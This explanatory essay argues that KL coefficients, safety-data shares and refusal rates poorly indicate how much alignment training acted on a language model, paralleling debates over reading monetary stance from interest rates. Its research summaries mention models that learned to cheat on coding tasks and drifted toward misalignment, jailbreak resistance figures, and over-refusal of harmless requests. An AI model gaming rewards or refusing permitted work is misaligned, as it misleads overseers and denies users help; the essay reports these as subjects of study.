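# Why training settings are poor indicators of how much alignment pressure a model receives

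## Training settings, intermediate readings and outcomes

A large language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is to follow a given passage. It produces an answer by repeating this step. Developers train these models in stages. Some of the later stages, called alignment training, concern conduct more than knowledge. Developers want the model to help with ordinary requests and refuse dangerous ones, even when someone tries to trick it.

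It is hard to observe how strongly alignment training acted on a particular model, so people rely on numbers that are easier to get. Some of these are training settings, which developers choose directly, such as the share of safety examples in the data. Others are intermediate readings, which someone has to measure on the model, such as how often it refuses. Both differ from the outcome, which is how the model behaves in the situations the training was for. Economists have long faced a similar problem with interest rates, which can be low while monetary policy is tight.

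### From predicting text to earning reward

Developers first pretrain the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its parameters so that it gives more probability to the token that comes next. The pretrained model can continue almost any kind of text, but it has not been trained specifically to answer as an assistant. Developers therefore collect requests paired with good answers and train the model to give those answers high probability, which is called supervised fine-tuning. For safety, some of the pairs consist of a dangerous request and a refusal.

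In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and a score determines which of them become more likely. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI described an early version of this method for language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They sampled four continuations of each text and asked people to pick the best. They used those choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score any continuation. Then they used the reward model to score text the language model generated, and adjusted the language model to get higher scores. For mathematics and code, developers now often replace the reward model with a program that checks whether the answer is right.

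A reward model is only reliable on text resembling what people judged. Push hard enough against it and the language model drifts into text that scores well and reads badly. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score:

R = r − β · ln(π / ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score for an answer, π is the probability that the model in training gives to that answer, ρ is the probability that a fixed earlier version, the reference model, gives to it, and β is the KL coefficient. If an answer has become ten times as likely as under the reference model, the logarithm is about 2.3, and its reward falls by about 2.3β.

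### The coefficient and the distance

Average that logarithm over the answers the model in training produces, and the result is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. For any two probability distributions P and Q the definition is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x))

with the sum running over all possible outcomes x. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Each possible answer to a dangerous prompt can be classed as either refusing or complying. If the reference model refuses half the time and the trained model refuses nine times in ten, the divergence of the trained model from the reference is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), which is 0.53 − 0.16, or about 0.37 nats. If training had gone wrong and the model refused only one time in ten, the same two terms would appear in the other order, and the divergence would still be 0.37 nats. The divergence measures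 how much the model changed, but not whether it improved. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point about the penalty, which controls how far a model moves and treats all departures alike.

Practitioners call the measured quantity the KL distance, but it isn't a true distance, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. One reason is that swapping the two models changes the value. Suppose the reference model complies with the dangerous prompt 1% of the time and the trained model complies 50% of the time. The divergence is 1.61 nats with the trained model first and 0.64 nats with the reference model first.

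The version with the trained model first, called the reverse KL, is the usual penalty in reinforcement learning. It averages over the trained model's own answers, so it is large when that model often gives answers that were rare under the reference. The forward KL puts the reference first and is large when the trained model has nearly stopped giving answers that the reference gave often. Supervised fine-tuning amounts to minimising a forward KL, with the example answers in place of the reference. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports better results in mathematics with the reverse form. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), an estimate of the reverse KL that is right on average can still produce systematically skewed updates, depending on how the programmer uses it. Because the form of the KL and the way it is estimated can both vary, two teams can report the same β and apply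 rather different penalties.

Divergence figures can also mislead because some researchers total the divergence over a whole answer and others average it per token. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 8 nats on continuations of 24 tokens. That target would look much smaller if reported as an average, about a third of a nat per token.

The KL coefficient, β, is a setting, and the KL distance is an intermediate reading. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes β as a price on movement away from the reference, which fits because a price alone doesn't tell you how much anyone bought. The distance also depends on the reward, the length of the run and a fair amount of luck. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances, which made the models hard to compare.

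The gap between the training setting and what happens during training is widest when the penalty coefficient, β, is zero. Lambert's *Lecture 10* shows a run on the open model OLMo 2 with β set to 0. The model's distance from the reference model rose and then fluctuated, while the reward climbed. Such runs are no longer unusual. Lambert notes that the developers of two Chinese models, GLM-5 and Kimi K3, left the penalty out in 2026. Because the coefficient is effectively zero for both models, it can't be used to tell their training runs apart.

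### Refusal rate and safety-data fraction

The refusal rate is the share of a given set of prompts that a model declines to answer, so what it means depends on the prompts. Refusing 95% of requests for help with poisoning someone is good, but a model that refuses 95% of questions about household bleach is close to useless. Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal, and researchers measure it with prompts that sound dangerous but aren't. The rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) removed refusals from a dataset by searching for words such as "sorry" and "cannot" near the start of each reply. They acknowledge that a language model would probably have identified refusals more accurately.

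The safety-data fraction is the share of training examples, or of training tokens, meant to teach safe behaviour. The two shares can differ greatly because refusals tend to be short. If 5% of the examples are refusals of 100 tokens and the rest are answers of 1,000 tokens, refusals make up about 0.5% of the tokens. The fraction also depends on which stages of training are counted. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports a 5% weight for safety tasks in one stage of reinforcement learning, which leaves out the safety examples in the supervised stage before it.

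Still, the 5% is a setting, because Beam's developers chose it and could have chosen 10%. The refusal rate is an intermediate reading. Although people often talk about a company "turning up" refusals, developers can't enter a refusal rate in a training configuration. They have to change the data, train again and measure the rate, repeating this until it is where they want it.

A model's refusal rate can change even when the training data and recipe stay the same. The Beam developers saw this when they enlarged the model in their safety stage from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters. Over-refusal fell by 48.7% in relative terms, while the pass rate on harmful requests slipped by 3.1%. An observer who saw only the drop in refusals might have wrongly concluded that the developers had relaxed their safety training.

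The starting model also matters. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares two versions of a model, one that finished pretraining on general web text and one that finished on safety-related text. Both then went through identical reinforcement learning on an unrelated task. They reached nearly the same accuracy on the task, 40.0% and 39.8%, but the version with the safety text lost far less of its tendency to refuse.

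Training settings do affect the refusal rate. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian-Portuguese model whose developers raised the number of harmful prompts used to generate refusal examples from 50 to 465. They kept the amount of general data constant, so its share of the mix fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. The change in the mix almost certainly contributed. But it is hard to infer a model's training from its refusal rate, because model size and starting point can also change that rate.

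### Pressure and being on target

Alignment pressure here means the change that alignment training causes in the targeted behaviour, compared with the same run without that training. If a model would have refused 60% of a set of dangerous requests without the training, and refuses 90% with it, the pressure on that behaviour was 30 percentage points. Measuring this properly takes two runs that differ only in the alignment training. Outsiders almost never have the second run, so they usually compare one model before and after a training stage. That comparison is fair only if nothing else in the stage affected the behaviour.

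Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, show why a comparison run is useful. They studied harmful training, but the same reasoning applies to alignment training. Working at the UK AI Security Institute, they trained open models on coding tasks that the models could pass by cheating, and tested whether learning to cheat made the models misbehave elsewhere. For comparison, they ran the same training with the cheats disabled. One 7-billion-parameter model ended with a misalignment score of 12.8%, among the worst they saw, but its comparison run had also drifted towards misalignment, so it was less clear how much of the score the cheating had caused. A 32-billion-parameter model scored only about 6%, but the evidence of an effect was stronger because the increase over its comparison run was statistically significant.

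A model is on target when it behaves as its developers want, however it got there. In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) put several instruction-tuned models through the same extra rounds of training and tested them against 20 kinds of jailbreak, meaning prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback raised the share of attacks that Qwen2.5-7B withstood from 82.8% to 90.4%, and the share that Llama-3.2-3B withstood from 95.6% to 96.0%. The Llama model ended up safer after a much smaller change because it already withstood most attacks before the extra training.

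Their supervised fine-tuning left the two models almost level, at 86.6% for Qwen and 86.1% for Llama, but Qwen had improved by 3.8 points and Llama had got worse by 9.5. Anyone who saw only the final results would have guessed that the training had affected both models in about the same way.

A model can also fall short of its target after a great deal of pressure. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), one open model's rate of unsafe answers fell from 39.0% before its later training to 3.9% after it, which would still be too high if the developers needed a rate below 1%.

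### Why a KL penalty can cut either way

Whether a large β reflects caution, and so strong alignment, depends on what the rest of the training rewards.

Start with a reward that favours safe answers. Shen and colleagues rewarded models for answers whose tokens they generated with high confidence, having found that the confident answers to harmful requests were mostly refusals. With β at 0.0001, the trained model withstood 99.7% of attacks. With β at 0.01, a penalty a hundred times heavier, it withstood 93.6%. The heavier penalty held the model closer to its less safe starting point, so it weakened the alignment training. (The light penalty had its own cost: the model lost 5.6 points on a test of general reasoning, which the researchers put down to overfitting on refusals.)

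When the reference model is already safe, a heavier KL penalty can protect its safety training from later fine-tuning. Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned an aligned model on subtly harmful legal advice, after which 25.3% of its answers to unrelated, everyday questions were misaligned. With a KL penalty towards the original model, the figure was 2.2%. These are single runs, but the penalty had a similar effect with bad medical and security advice. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained five models for safety, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics without any penalty. Consistent with this, safety scores fell as the models moved further from their safety-trained versions, though larger models lost less.

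The penalty can also block harmless learning, though. Kaczér and colleagues tried to teach their model a form of algebra in which the symbols for the operations had swapped meanings. The model got 30% of the first altered set right without the penalty and none with it. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language the model had barely seen, so it's hard to say how often this problem would matter in practice.

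The coefficient β may also not affect safety. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning on mathematics and code with a KL penalty. They proved that if an answer's chance of earning the reward is statistically independent of its chance of being safe, the best policy under the penalty is on average exactly as safe as the reference model, whatever the value of β. A badly designed reward could violate this independence assumption, but models trained this way kept their guardrails in the paper's tests on five sets of harmful prompts.

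Someone who knows only that a developer used a β of 0.01 can't tell whether the penalty held back the alignment training, shielded it or made no difference. They would also need to know what the reward favoured and how the reference model behaved. With enough context, the settings and intermediate readings may show how much alignment pressure a model received. It may also be that only the model's behaviour can show this, and only by comparison with how it would have behaved without the training.

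## The dispute over reading monetary policy from interest rates

Central banks try to keep inflation low, and some, including the US Federal Reserve (the Fed), also try to keep employment high. Their best-known tool is a short-term interest rate. The Fed sets a target range for the federal funds rate, which banks charge one another for overnight loans, and other borrowing costs tend to follow that rate. The target range is a setting, like the KL coefficient, while inflation and employment are outcomes.

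When the Fed cuts this rate, most people say it has loosened policy, and when the rate is low, they say policy is loose. Economists use "stance" to mean how tight or loose policy is relative to what its goal requires. The economist Milton Friedman argued for three decades that reading the stance from the level of interest rates was a mistake. In his view, low rates were usually a sign that money had been tight.

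### How easy money ends up raising rates

Friedman set out the mechanism in his 1967 presidential address to the American Economic Association, published in 1968. Economists agree on its first step, which they call the liquidity effect. When a central bank creates money and buys bonds with it, the price of bonds rises. Because a bond's payments are fixed, a higher price means a lower yield. Banks also have more to lend, so interest rates fall.

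People then spend some of the extra money, and incomes rise. With higher incomes, they want to hold more cash and borrow more, which pushes rates back up. Prices also start to rise, so the extra money buys less. By now, rates may be back where they started. If the central bank keeps money growing faster than before, people come to expect inflation. Lenders then ask for a higher rate to make up for it, which is called the Fisher effect, and borrowers agree because they will repay in dollars that buy less.

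Suppose lenders want to earn 2% after inflation and expect prices to rise by 2% a year. They will charge about 4%. A burst of easy money might first bring that down to 3%. But once everyone expects 6% inflation, lenders who still want their 2% will charge 8%. Someone who saw only the 8% rate might well conclude that money was tight. Tight money raises rates at first and lowers them later, as spending weakens and people come to expect less inflation.

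In a 1997 newspaper article about Japan, Friedman wrote, "Low interest rates are generally a sign that money has been tight." Sumner (2016) quotes the line in *Nudging the Fed Toward a Rules-Based Policy Regime* and defends most of the idea behind it. Friedman used "has been" because he was treating a low rate as evidence about the policy of the past few years, which may differ from what the central bank did last week.

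Bernanke (2003) reports in *Remarks by Governor Ben S. Bernanke* that later research has largely confirmed the delays Friedman described. Total spending responds to a monetary expansion after one or two quarters, and after twelve to eighteen months the effect is mostly on inflation. Today's interest rate therefore combines the early effects of recent decisions with the late effects of older ones. Sumner points out that the present is the long run of whatever the central bank did a year or two ago, though people tend to think of the "long run" as the future. If rates rise after a central bank loosens policy, the bank may seem to have reversed its policy, even though the rise is a delayed result of the loosening.

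Friedman's "generally" is a strong claim, since it means that interest rates usually point in the wrong direction and are not just noisy. Sumner doubts that this is always true, because economists would be unlikely to have linked low rates with easy money without some evidence. Because of the liquidity effect, a fall in rates just after an unexpected injection of money does reflect easier policy.

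The Great Depression was Friedman's main example. Short-term rates in the United States fell close to zero in the 1930s, and the monetary base, which is the currency and bank reserves that the Fed itself issues, grew from about $7.0 billion at the end of 1929 to $23.7 billion at the end of 1941. Both facts look like easy money. Yet prices and total spending fell sharply, and in 1963 Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued that contractionary monetary policy had caused the Depression. Sumner's explanation is that demand for base money soared. Holding cash costs almost nothing when rates are near zero, and people had good reason to distrust the alternatives. The Fed supplied more money, but less than people wanted to hold. (Much of the growth in the base also came after the worst years, so the total makes the Fed's response look faster than it was.)

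Friedman had Japan in mind in 1997. Its interest rates were near zero, but he thought its monetary policy was quite contractionary. Sumner notes that Japan's GDP deflator, a broad price index, rarely moved by more than 1% in any recent year but fell by more than 15% between 1993 and 2013. A change of 1% in a single year could look like stable prices. But if people expect prices to fall by 1% a year, a loan at 0% still costs the borrower 1% in real terms, and the central bank can't easily push the rate much lower.

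In 1938 the British economist Joan Robinson made the opposite mistake. She argued that easy money could not have caused Germany's hyperinflation because German interest rates had not been low, but Germany's monetary base had grown more than a billionfold between 1920 and 1923.

### Bernanke runs out of indicators

Ben Bernanke, then a governor of the Fed and later its chairman, gave his 2003 speech at a conference in Dallas in honour of Milton and Rose Friedman. He endorsed almost all of Milton Friedman's account of how money affects the economy, but not his preferred measure of the stance of monetary policy, the growth of the money supply.

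Bernanke objected that money growth can change for reasons unrelated to the Fed. A wave of mortgage refinancing can shift it in the short run, and new financial products can do so over longer periods. M2, a measure of money that includes savings deposits, had recently fallen, and Bernanke warned against taking that as a sign of tight policy. He regretted losing the indicator, since "we don't really have anything satisfactory to replace it."

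Nominal interest rates, the rates that banks quote, are not a reliable measure of whether money is tight or easy. A high nominal rate can go with either, depending on how much inflation people expect. Bernanke said that mistaking low nominal rates for easy money had caused major problems in the 1930s and perhaps in Japan.

The natural alternative is the real interest rate, which subtracts expected inflation. Bernanke found this measure imperfect as well, because it reflects influences such as productivity growth in addition to monetary policy. If firms discover profitable new uses for machinery, they will want to borrow more, and real rates can rise without any decision by the central bank. Sumner makes the same objection in terms of growth, arguing that a real rate of 2% means something different in a boom than in a deep depression.

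After rejecting all three measures, Bernanke concluded that the only way to tell whether an economy has a "stable monetary background" is to look at outcomes such as inflation and nominal GDP growth. Nominal GDP is the value, at current prices, of everything an economy produces, so it grows when output or prices rise. He added that a central bank might have to move its interest rate a lot to keep the background stable, much as a thermostat runs the furnace harder on a cold day.

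A stable background can only be judged over a long period, and Bernanke's evidence for it was two decades of falling inflation around the world. His test suits judging a central bank's record, but it is less obviously useful for deciding whether policy is tight this month, which is what people usually want to know when they ask about the stance.

### Stance as expected spending against a target

Scott Sumner, an economist at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, wanted a definition that worked in real time. He noticed that critics of using interest rates to judge monetary policy had not agreed on a replacement. Friedman favoured broad measures of money, and Bernanke looked to nominal GDP and inflation. Frederic Mishkin, another former Fed governor, recommended watching the prices of assets such as shares and property. His widely used textbook warned against always equating a fall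 in short-term rates with easing.

Sumner's proposal combines Bernanke's choice of variable with Mishkin's preference for market prices. Under it, policy is easy when people expect nominal GDP to grow faster than the target, and tight when they expect it to grow more slowly. With a 4% target, for example, expected growth of 6% would mean easy money and expected growth of 2% would mean tight money, whatever the interest rate. Sumner says the same reasoning would work with a different goal, such as 2% inflation.

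He suggested that the Fed get the forecast by setting up and subsidising a futures market, where traders would buy and sell contracts that pay out according to nominal GDP. He thought this would be cheap, since researchers had created artificial prediction markets for less than a million dollars. Without such a market, the Fed would have to rely on its own forecast.

Under this definition, a central bank tightens policy if it does nothing when people start to hoard cash and expected spending falls. Friedman and Schwartz had already put much of the blame for the Depression on the Fed's failure to stop banks from collapsing.

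Sumner's measure compares expected spending with a goal, rather than comparing the economy with one in which the central bank acted differently. This makes it closer to a measure of whether the economy is on target than to a measure of alignment pressure. A central bank that fought hard against a collapse and failed would get the same label as one that caused the collapse.

### The cuts of 2007 and 2008

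Between August 2007 and the following spring, the Fed cut its policy rate from 5.25% to 2%. Nearly all commentators called this easy money. But Sumner points out that the monetary base, which had been growing by about 5% a year, stopped growing over the same nine months.

In the textbook account, the Fed lowers rates by adding money, so the cuts should have made the monetary base grow. The base stayed about constant, and Sumner concludes that demand for base money fell. On his reading, weaker demand lowered the interest rate that balances the supply and demand for money, and the Fed cut its target by about as much, so the cuts added no stimulus.

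The Treasury sells bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so their yield is a real interest rate. Between early July and early December 2008, the yield on the five-year version rose from under 0.6% to over 4%, one of the sharpest rises on record over so short a period. Anyone who judged policy by real rates should have been alarmed to see them jump in a deepening recession, but Sumner found hardly any criticism of policy on those grounds.

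Other markets moved in the same direction. From July to December, commodity prices fell by roughly half and the dollar rose by 15% against other currencies. The inflation rate implied by bond prices fell below zero. Over the five years after mid-2008, nominal GDP grew more slowly than in any comparable period since the early 1930s.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Sumner himself considers the monetary base a poor guide when spending is falling, and the base grew quickly once rates were close to zero. The bond yields are also questionable because they include compensation for risk as well as a real interest rate. In a panic, investors may sell whatever they can and pay extra for assets that are easy to trade, so part of the rise in yields probably reflected the panic itself. The simultaneous moves in so many markets, followed by years of weak spending, are harder to dismiss.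 Sumner leaves open whether tight money caused the recession, but says that economists should not have ruled it out just because rates were low.

Mainstream economists can reach a similar view of 2008 without giving up on interest rates. They compare the real rate with the neutral rate, or r-star, which is the real rate at which policy neither stimulates nor restrains the economy:

gap = i − πᵉ − r*

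Here i is the policy rate, πᵉ is expected inflation and r* is the neutral rate. Policy is tight when the gap is positive and loose when it is negative.

A central bank can cut rates quickly and still fall behind if the neutral rate falls faster. In *Assessing a Medium-Run Natural Rate of Interest* (2026), Vasco Cúrdia of the San Francisco Fed estimates a version of the neutral rate that puts most weight on the next five years, and finds that it fell by nearly 5 percentage points in the first year of the 2008 crisis. The Fed's cut from 5.25% to 2% was 3.25 points, so policy would have become about 1.75 points tighter relative to the neutral rate, and a drop in expected inflation would have tightened it further. This is only a rough illustration, because the two periods don't match exactly and the Fed went on cutting until its rate was near zero.

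### One interest rate, two readings in 2026

In August 2026 the Fed's target for its policy rate was 3.5–3.75%. Cúrdia subtracted inflation of about 3%, which left a real rate of 0.5–0.75%. That was below his estimate of the neutral rate, about 1.5%, so by that measure policy was somewhat loose.

Most of the Fed's policymakers disagreed and thought that policy was restrictive or possibly neutral, as Saphir (2026) reported in *One neutral rate estimate suggests Fed's policy stance is accommodative, paper says*. The policymakers publish the rate they think will be appropriate in the longer run, and the actual rate was about half a point above it.

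Different estimates of the neutral rate explain only 0.4 points of the 1.4-point gap between the two readings of policy. The policymakers' median longer-run rate was 3.1%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Comparing the FOMC’s Estimate of R-Star with Alternative Estimates* (2026). Subtracting the Fed's 2% inflation target gives a neutral real rate of 1.1%, which is 0.4 points below Cúrdia's. The other full point comes from inflation. Cúrdia subtracted the 3% inflation that Americans were actually experiencing, while comparing 3.5–3.75% directly with a longer-run rate of 3.1% amounts to assuming 2% inflation in both rates.

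| Inflation subtracted | Real policy rate | Against the Fed's 1.1% | Against Cúrdia's 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (recent) | 0.5–0.75% | 0.35–0.6 points loose | 0.75–1 point loose |
| 2% (target) | 1.5–1.75% | 0.4–0.65 points tight | neutral to 0.25 points tight |

In this case, whether policy looks loose depends on which inflation figure is used and hardly at all on which neutral rate is used. Both inflation figures are defensible. The formula calls for expected inflation, and recent inflation is a common stand-in for what people expect over the next few months. Longer-term expectations were still consistent with the 2% target in September, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026).

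The choice of neutral-rate estimate could matter a great deal, because estimates vary widely. The St. Louis Fed compared six of them for the last quarter of 2025. The lowest, from a well-known statistical model, was a little under 1%, and the highest, from the prices of inflation-protected bonds, was a little over 3%. The average was 1.43%. A real policy rate of 2% would be tight by the lowest estimate and loose by the highest, and each estimate has its own margin of error. In his 1967 address, Friedman warned that a central bank cannot know the neutral rate, which he called the natural rate, and that it changes from time to time.

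On 16 September 2026 the Fed raised the target range for its policy rate by a quarter of a point to 3.75–4%, the first increase in three years (Revell, 2026, *Federal Reserve hikes interest rates for first time since 2023*). It left the range unchanged on 28 October by a vote of 10–2, and traders were betting on another rise in December (Gioino, 2026, *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms*). The minutes of the October meeting called the decision "a close call", according to Rogers (2026) in *The Fed came close to an October rate hike, FOMC minutes show*.

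A higher policy rate doesn't guarantee a higher real one. Federal Reserve staff estimated that consumer prices had risen by 3.6% in the year to August under a new statistical method, or 3.2% without energy and many foods. Subtracting 3.2% from the new policy rate gives a real rate of 0.55–0.8%, almost the same as Cúrdia's figure from before the increase. Subtracting 3.6% gives 0.15–0.4%. Cúrdia's 3% was a round number, so this doesn't prove that the real rate fell, but there is little sign that it rose by a quarter of a point.

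At the same meeting, the policymakers' benchmark, their median estimate of the longer-run rate, rose from 3.1% to 3.2%, according to 华尔街见闻's *美联储点阵图*, a Chinese news report on the projections. So part of the increase only kept pace with their higher estimate of the neutral rate.

The Fed's chairman, Kevin Warsh, avoided this arithmetic. Explaining the September increase, Warsh (2026), in *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, said he would be "hard-pressed" to describe broad financial conditions as restrictive, adding, "So we removed a dose of accommodation." Financial conditions include the availability of credit, and they are closer than the policy rate to the results the Fed cares about. In the late October transcript of the same title, Warsh said conditions were tighter, but he was "unwilling and unable to call them tight."

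Sumner's definition gives another reading. In September, the median policymaker projected real growth of 2.3% and inflation of 3.7% for 2026, which imply nominal GDP growth of about 6%. For 2027 the figures are 2.4% and 2.3%, or about 4.7%. (The sums are approximate because the Fed's inflation measure covers only consumer spending.) Policy looks loose in both years against a 4% target, but against a 5% target, which Sumner also uses as an example, it looks loose in 2026 and slightly tight in 2027. His approach therefore requires an agreed target instead of an estimate of the neutral rate, and the Fed has never adopted a target for nominal GDP.

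### When interest rates are informative

The formula for the gap also shows that the ordinary reading of interest rates is right when expected inflation and the neutral rate stay the same. A quarter-point rise in the policy rate then tightens policy by exactly a quarter of a point. New Keynesian economists, whose models central banks use widely, think about the stance in roughly this way. They consider the policy rate informative as long as the neutral rate is stable or its movements can be tracked.

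That condition is much easier to meet over a few weeks than over a decade. The neutral rate probably didn't move much from one day to the next in September 2026, so it was reasonable to call the Fed's increase a tightening. It would have been much riskier to call the resulting rate of 3.75–4% tight. Warsh's distinction between "tighter" and "tight" makes sense for the same reason.

Some evidence suggests that interest rates can be informative over longer periods too. In 1992 Bernanke himself, with Alan Blinder, found that the federal funds rate predicted the later course of the American economy very well. They argued that this was because the rate moved mostly in response to the Fed's decisions about how many reserves to supply, rather than changes in how many reserves banks wanted. This is compatible with his 2003 speech, because a surprise change in the rate can reveal a policy decision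 even when the level of the rate reveals little about the stance of policy. He also said in that speech that the usefulness of any indicator can depend on how the central bank runs its operations, so a result from one period may not hold in the next.

In 1993 the economist John Taylor found that a simple rule described the Fed's decisions from 1987 to 1992 well. The interest rate in the rule depended on inflation, how far output was from full capacity, and a constant that stands in for the neutral rate. So treating the neutral rate as fixed did little harm for those few years.

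Treating the neutral rate as constant can do more harm when the rate moves. In Cúrdia's simulation, inflation and employment missed their targets by much more when the central bank did this than when it tracked the rate. The size of the difference depends on his model, in which the neutral rate moves a lot. His estimate of the medium-run rate fell by nearly 4 percentage points in the pandemic, while a widely used long-run estimate barely changed.

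Tracking the neutral rate also has a drawback, because the estimates contain errors. A rougher but steadier benchmark can be more useful than one that is right in principle but hard to measure. In Cúrdia's simulations, a central bank that knew the short-run neutral rate exactly could keep unemployment about 0.2 points closer to target than one that used his medium-run version. With realistic measurement errors, the medium-run version did better by a little less than 0.1 points.

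### Objections to judging policy by its results

In 1931 the Harvard economist John H. Williams wrote that nobody can observe the natural, or neutral, rate; "like faith, it is seen by its works." On his account, whether the central bank's rate matched the natural rate is judged entirely by whether prices are stable. No result could therefore show that a central bank had set the right rate and prices had gone wrong for some other reason. The St. Louis Fed quotes Williams alongside Friedman's warning.

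Defining the stance directly by results makes the same circularity explicit. If "tight money" means that spending fell short of its target, then the claim that tight money caused a collapse in spending is true by definition and explains nothing. The New Keynesian approach only partly avoids this problem, because economists estimate the neutral rate from data on growth, inflation and interest rates. Critics of these models point out that the central bank's own actions can influence the estimates.

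Results also arrive late, because monetary policy takes a year or more to have its main effect on inflation, and statisticians then need time to measure it. They also revise their figures. In October 2026, Warsh noted that the estimate of American growth in the first half of the year had risen from 1.8% to 2.4%. An official who waited for reliable data would be judging decisions made well over a year earlier.

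Inflation can also rise because of events unrelated to monetary policy. A war that disrupts oil supplies, for example, raises prices and reduces output even if the central bank has changed nothing. The Federal Reserve's staff attributed most of the rise in American inflation over the year ending August 2026 to past tariffs, energy and other costs linked to geopolitical events, and more expensive technology goods. Someone who took all inflation above 2% as evidence of loose monetary policy would overestimate how loose it was.

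Sumner prefers nominal GDP to inflation partly for this reason. In a supply shock, prices rise and output falls, so the two partly cancel out in nominal GDP. Easy money raises both, so nominal GDP grows faster than prices. Nominal GDP doesn't perfectly distinguish easy money from a supply shock, since a severe shock could still change total spending, but it is a better guide than inflation alone.

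Sumner uses market forecasts to get around the delay in official nominal GDP figures, which take longer to arrive than those for inflation. Traders can revise their expectations within minutes. Forecasts also help with the circularity. If "tight" means that traders expect spending to fall short, the claim that tight money leads to recessions could be false, because traders might expect weak spending and be wrong. In late 2008, before the five years of unusually slow nominal GDP growth were over, bond prices implied that consumer prices would fall. This is roughly the kind of early warning Sumner wants.

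The delay matters less when judging past decisions. Sumner also proposed that the Fed state after each meeting whether total spending had turned out higher or lower than it wanted. This would come too late to change the original decision, but it would make it harder for the Fed to miss in the same direction thirty times in a row without explaining why.

Market forecasts are imperfect because bond prices include compensation for risk, and prices in a nominal GDP market probably would too. The Fed's own projections, Sumner's fallback, have a different flaw because each policymaker assumes that the Fed will follow the policy he or she considers appropriate. Such a projection will tend to return to target even if current policy is badly wrong.

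Even an accurate market forecast would not show why spending was expected to fall short. Traders may be reacting to something the Fed did, or to a banking crisis that it failed to offset. Both count as tight money under Sumner's definition. That is reasonable if the aim is to hold the Fed responsible for total spending, but an economist who wants to know how much the Fed itself contributed would still have to estimate what would have happened if it had acted differently.

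## What a KL coefficient implies in theory

The KL coefficient, β, shows how much alignment pressure a model receives only if you know what to compare it with. The mathematics is simple enough to show exactly how β combines with the reward and the reference model.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, a model's policy is the set of probabilities it gives to its possible answers. (The word has nothing to do with monetary policy.) Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy π that maximises

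J(π) = average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the reference model's policy. The best policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here y is an answer, r(y) is its reward, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Together, the penalty and reward multiply each answer's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) calls this "exponentially tilting" the original policy.

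The proof takes a few lines. Rearranging the formula gives the reward as

r(y) = β · ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · ln Z

Put this into J, and the reference model cancels out:

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so J is highest when π equals π*. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the result similarly, without calculus. He notes that physicists have long known the formula as the Boltzmann distribution, with β as the temperature, and that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

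When comparing two answers, a and b, Z cancels as well:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

The coefficient, β, appears only once in the formula, where it divides the gap between the two rewards. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, used this version of the formula to predict when a trained policy would switch from one good answer to another. One answer had a reward of 0.75 and a probability of about 1.7% under the reference model. The other had a reward of 1 but a probability of 0.26%. The formula gives a switch at a β of about 0.13, and in their simulation it happened between 0.15 and 0.10.

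### Two models and two coefficients

Suppose a model can answer a dangerous request safely or unsafely, and the reward for the safe answer is higher by 1. Model A already answers safely 99% of the time, so the odds of a safe answer are 99 to 1. With a KL coefficient β of 0.5, training multiplies those odds by e², or about 7.4, and A ends up answering safely 99.9% of the time. Model B starts out answering safely 10% of the time. With a β of 0.25, training multiplies its odds by e⁴, or about 55, and B ends up answering safely 86% of the time.

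| Model | Safe before | β | Safe after | KL distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 0.5 | 99.9% | 0.006 nats |
| B | 10% | 0.25 | 86% | 1.58 nats |
| A, with B's coefficient | 99% | 0.25 | 99.98% | 0.009 nats |
| B, with A's coefficient | 10% | 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 nats |

B moved more than 250 times as far from its reference model as A did, and it received far more alignment pressure (76 percentage points, against less than one for A). Yet B still gives unsafe answers about a hundred times as often. A would remain the safer model even if the coefficients were swapped, because it started out so much safer. To make B as safe as A, its developers would need a β of about 0.11, which would put B 2.29 nats from its reference model, compared with 0.006 nats for A.

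The scale of the rewards matters just as much. If A's developers scored answers from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the gap of 1 would become a gap of 10. Raising β from 0.5 to 5 would then leave the best policy unchanged, though the second setup might seem to have a much heavier penalty. Adding the same number to every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged. Some training methods rescale rewards during training. GRPO, a widely used method, usually divides rewards by their spread among the answers to the same prompt, so the effective gap can differ between prompts.

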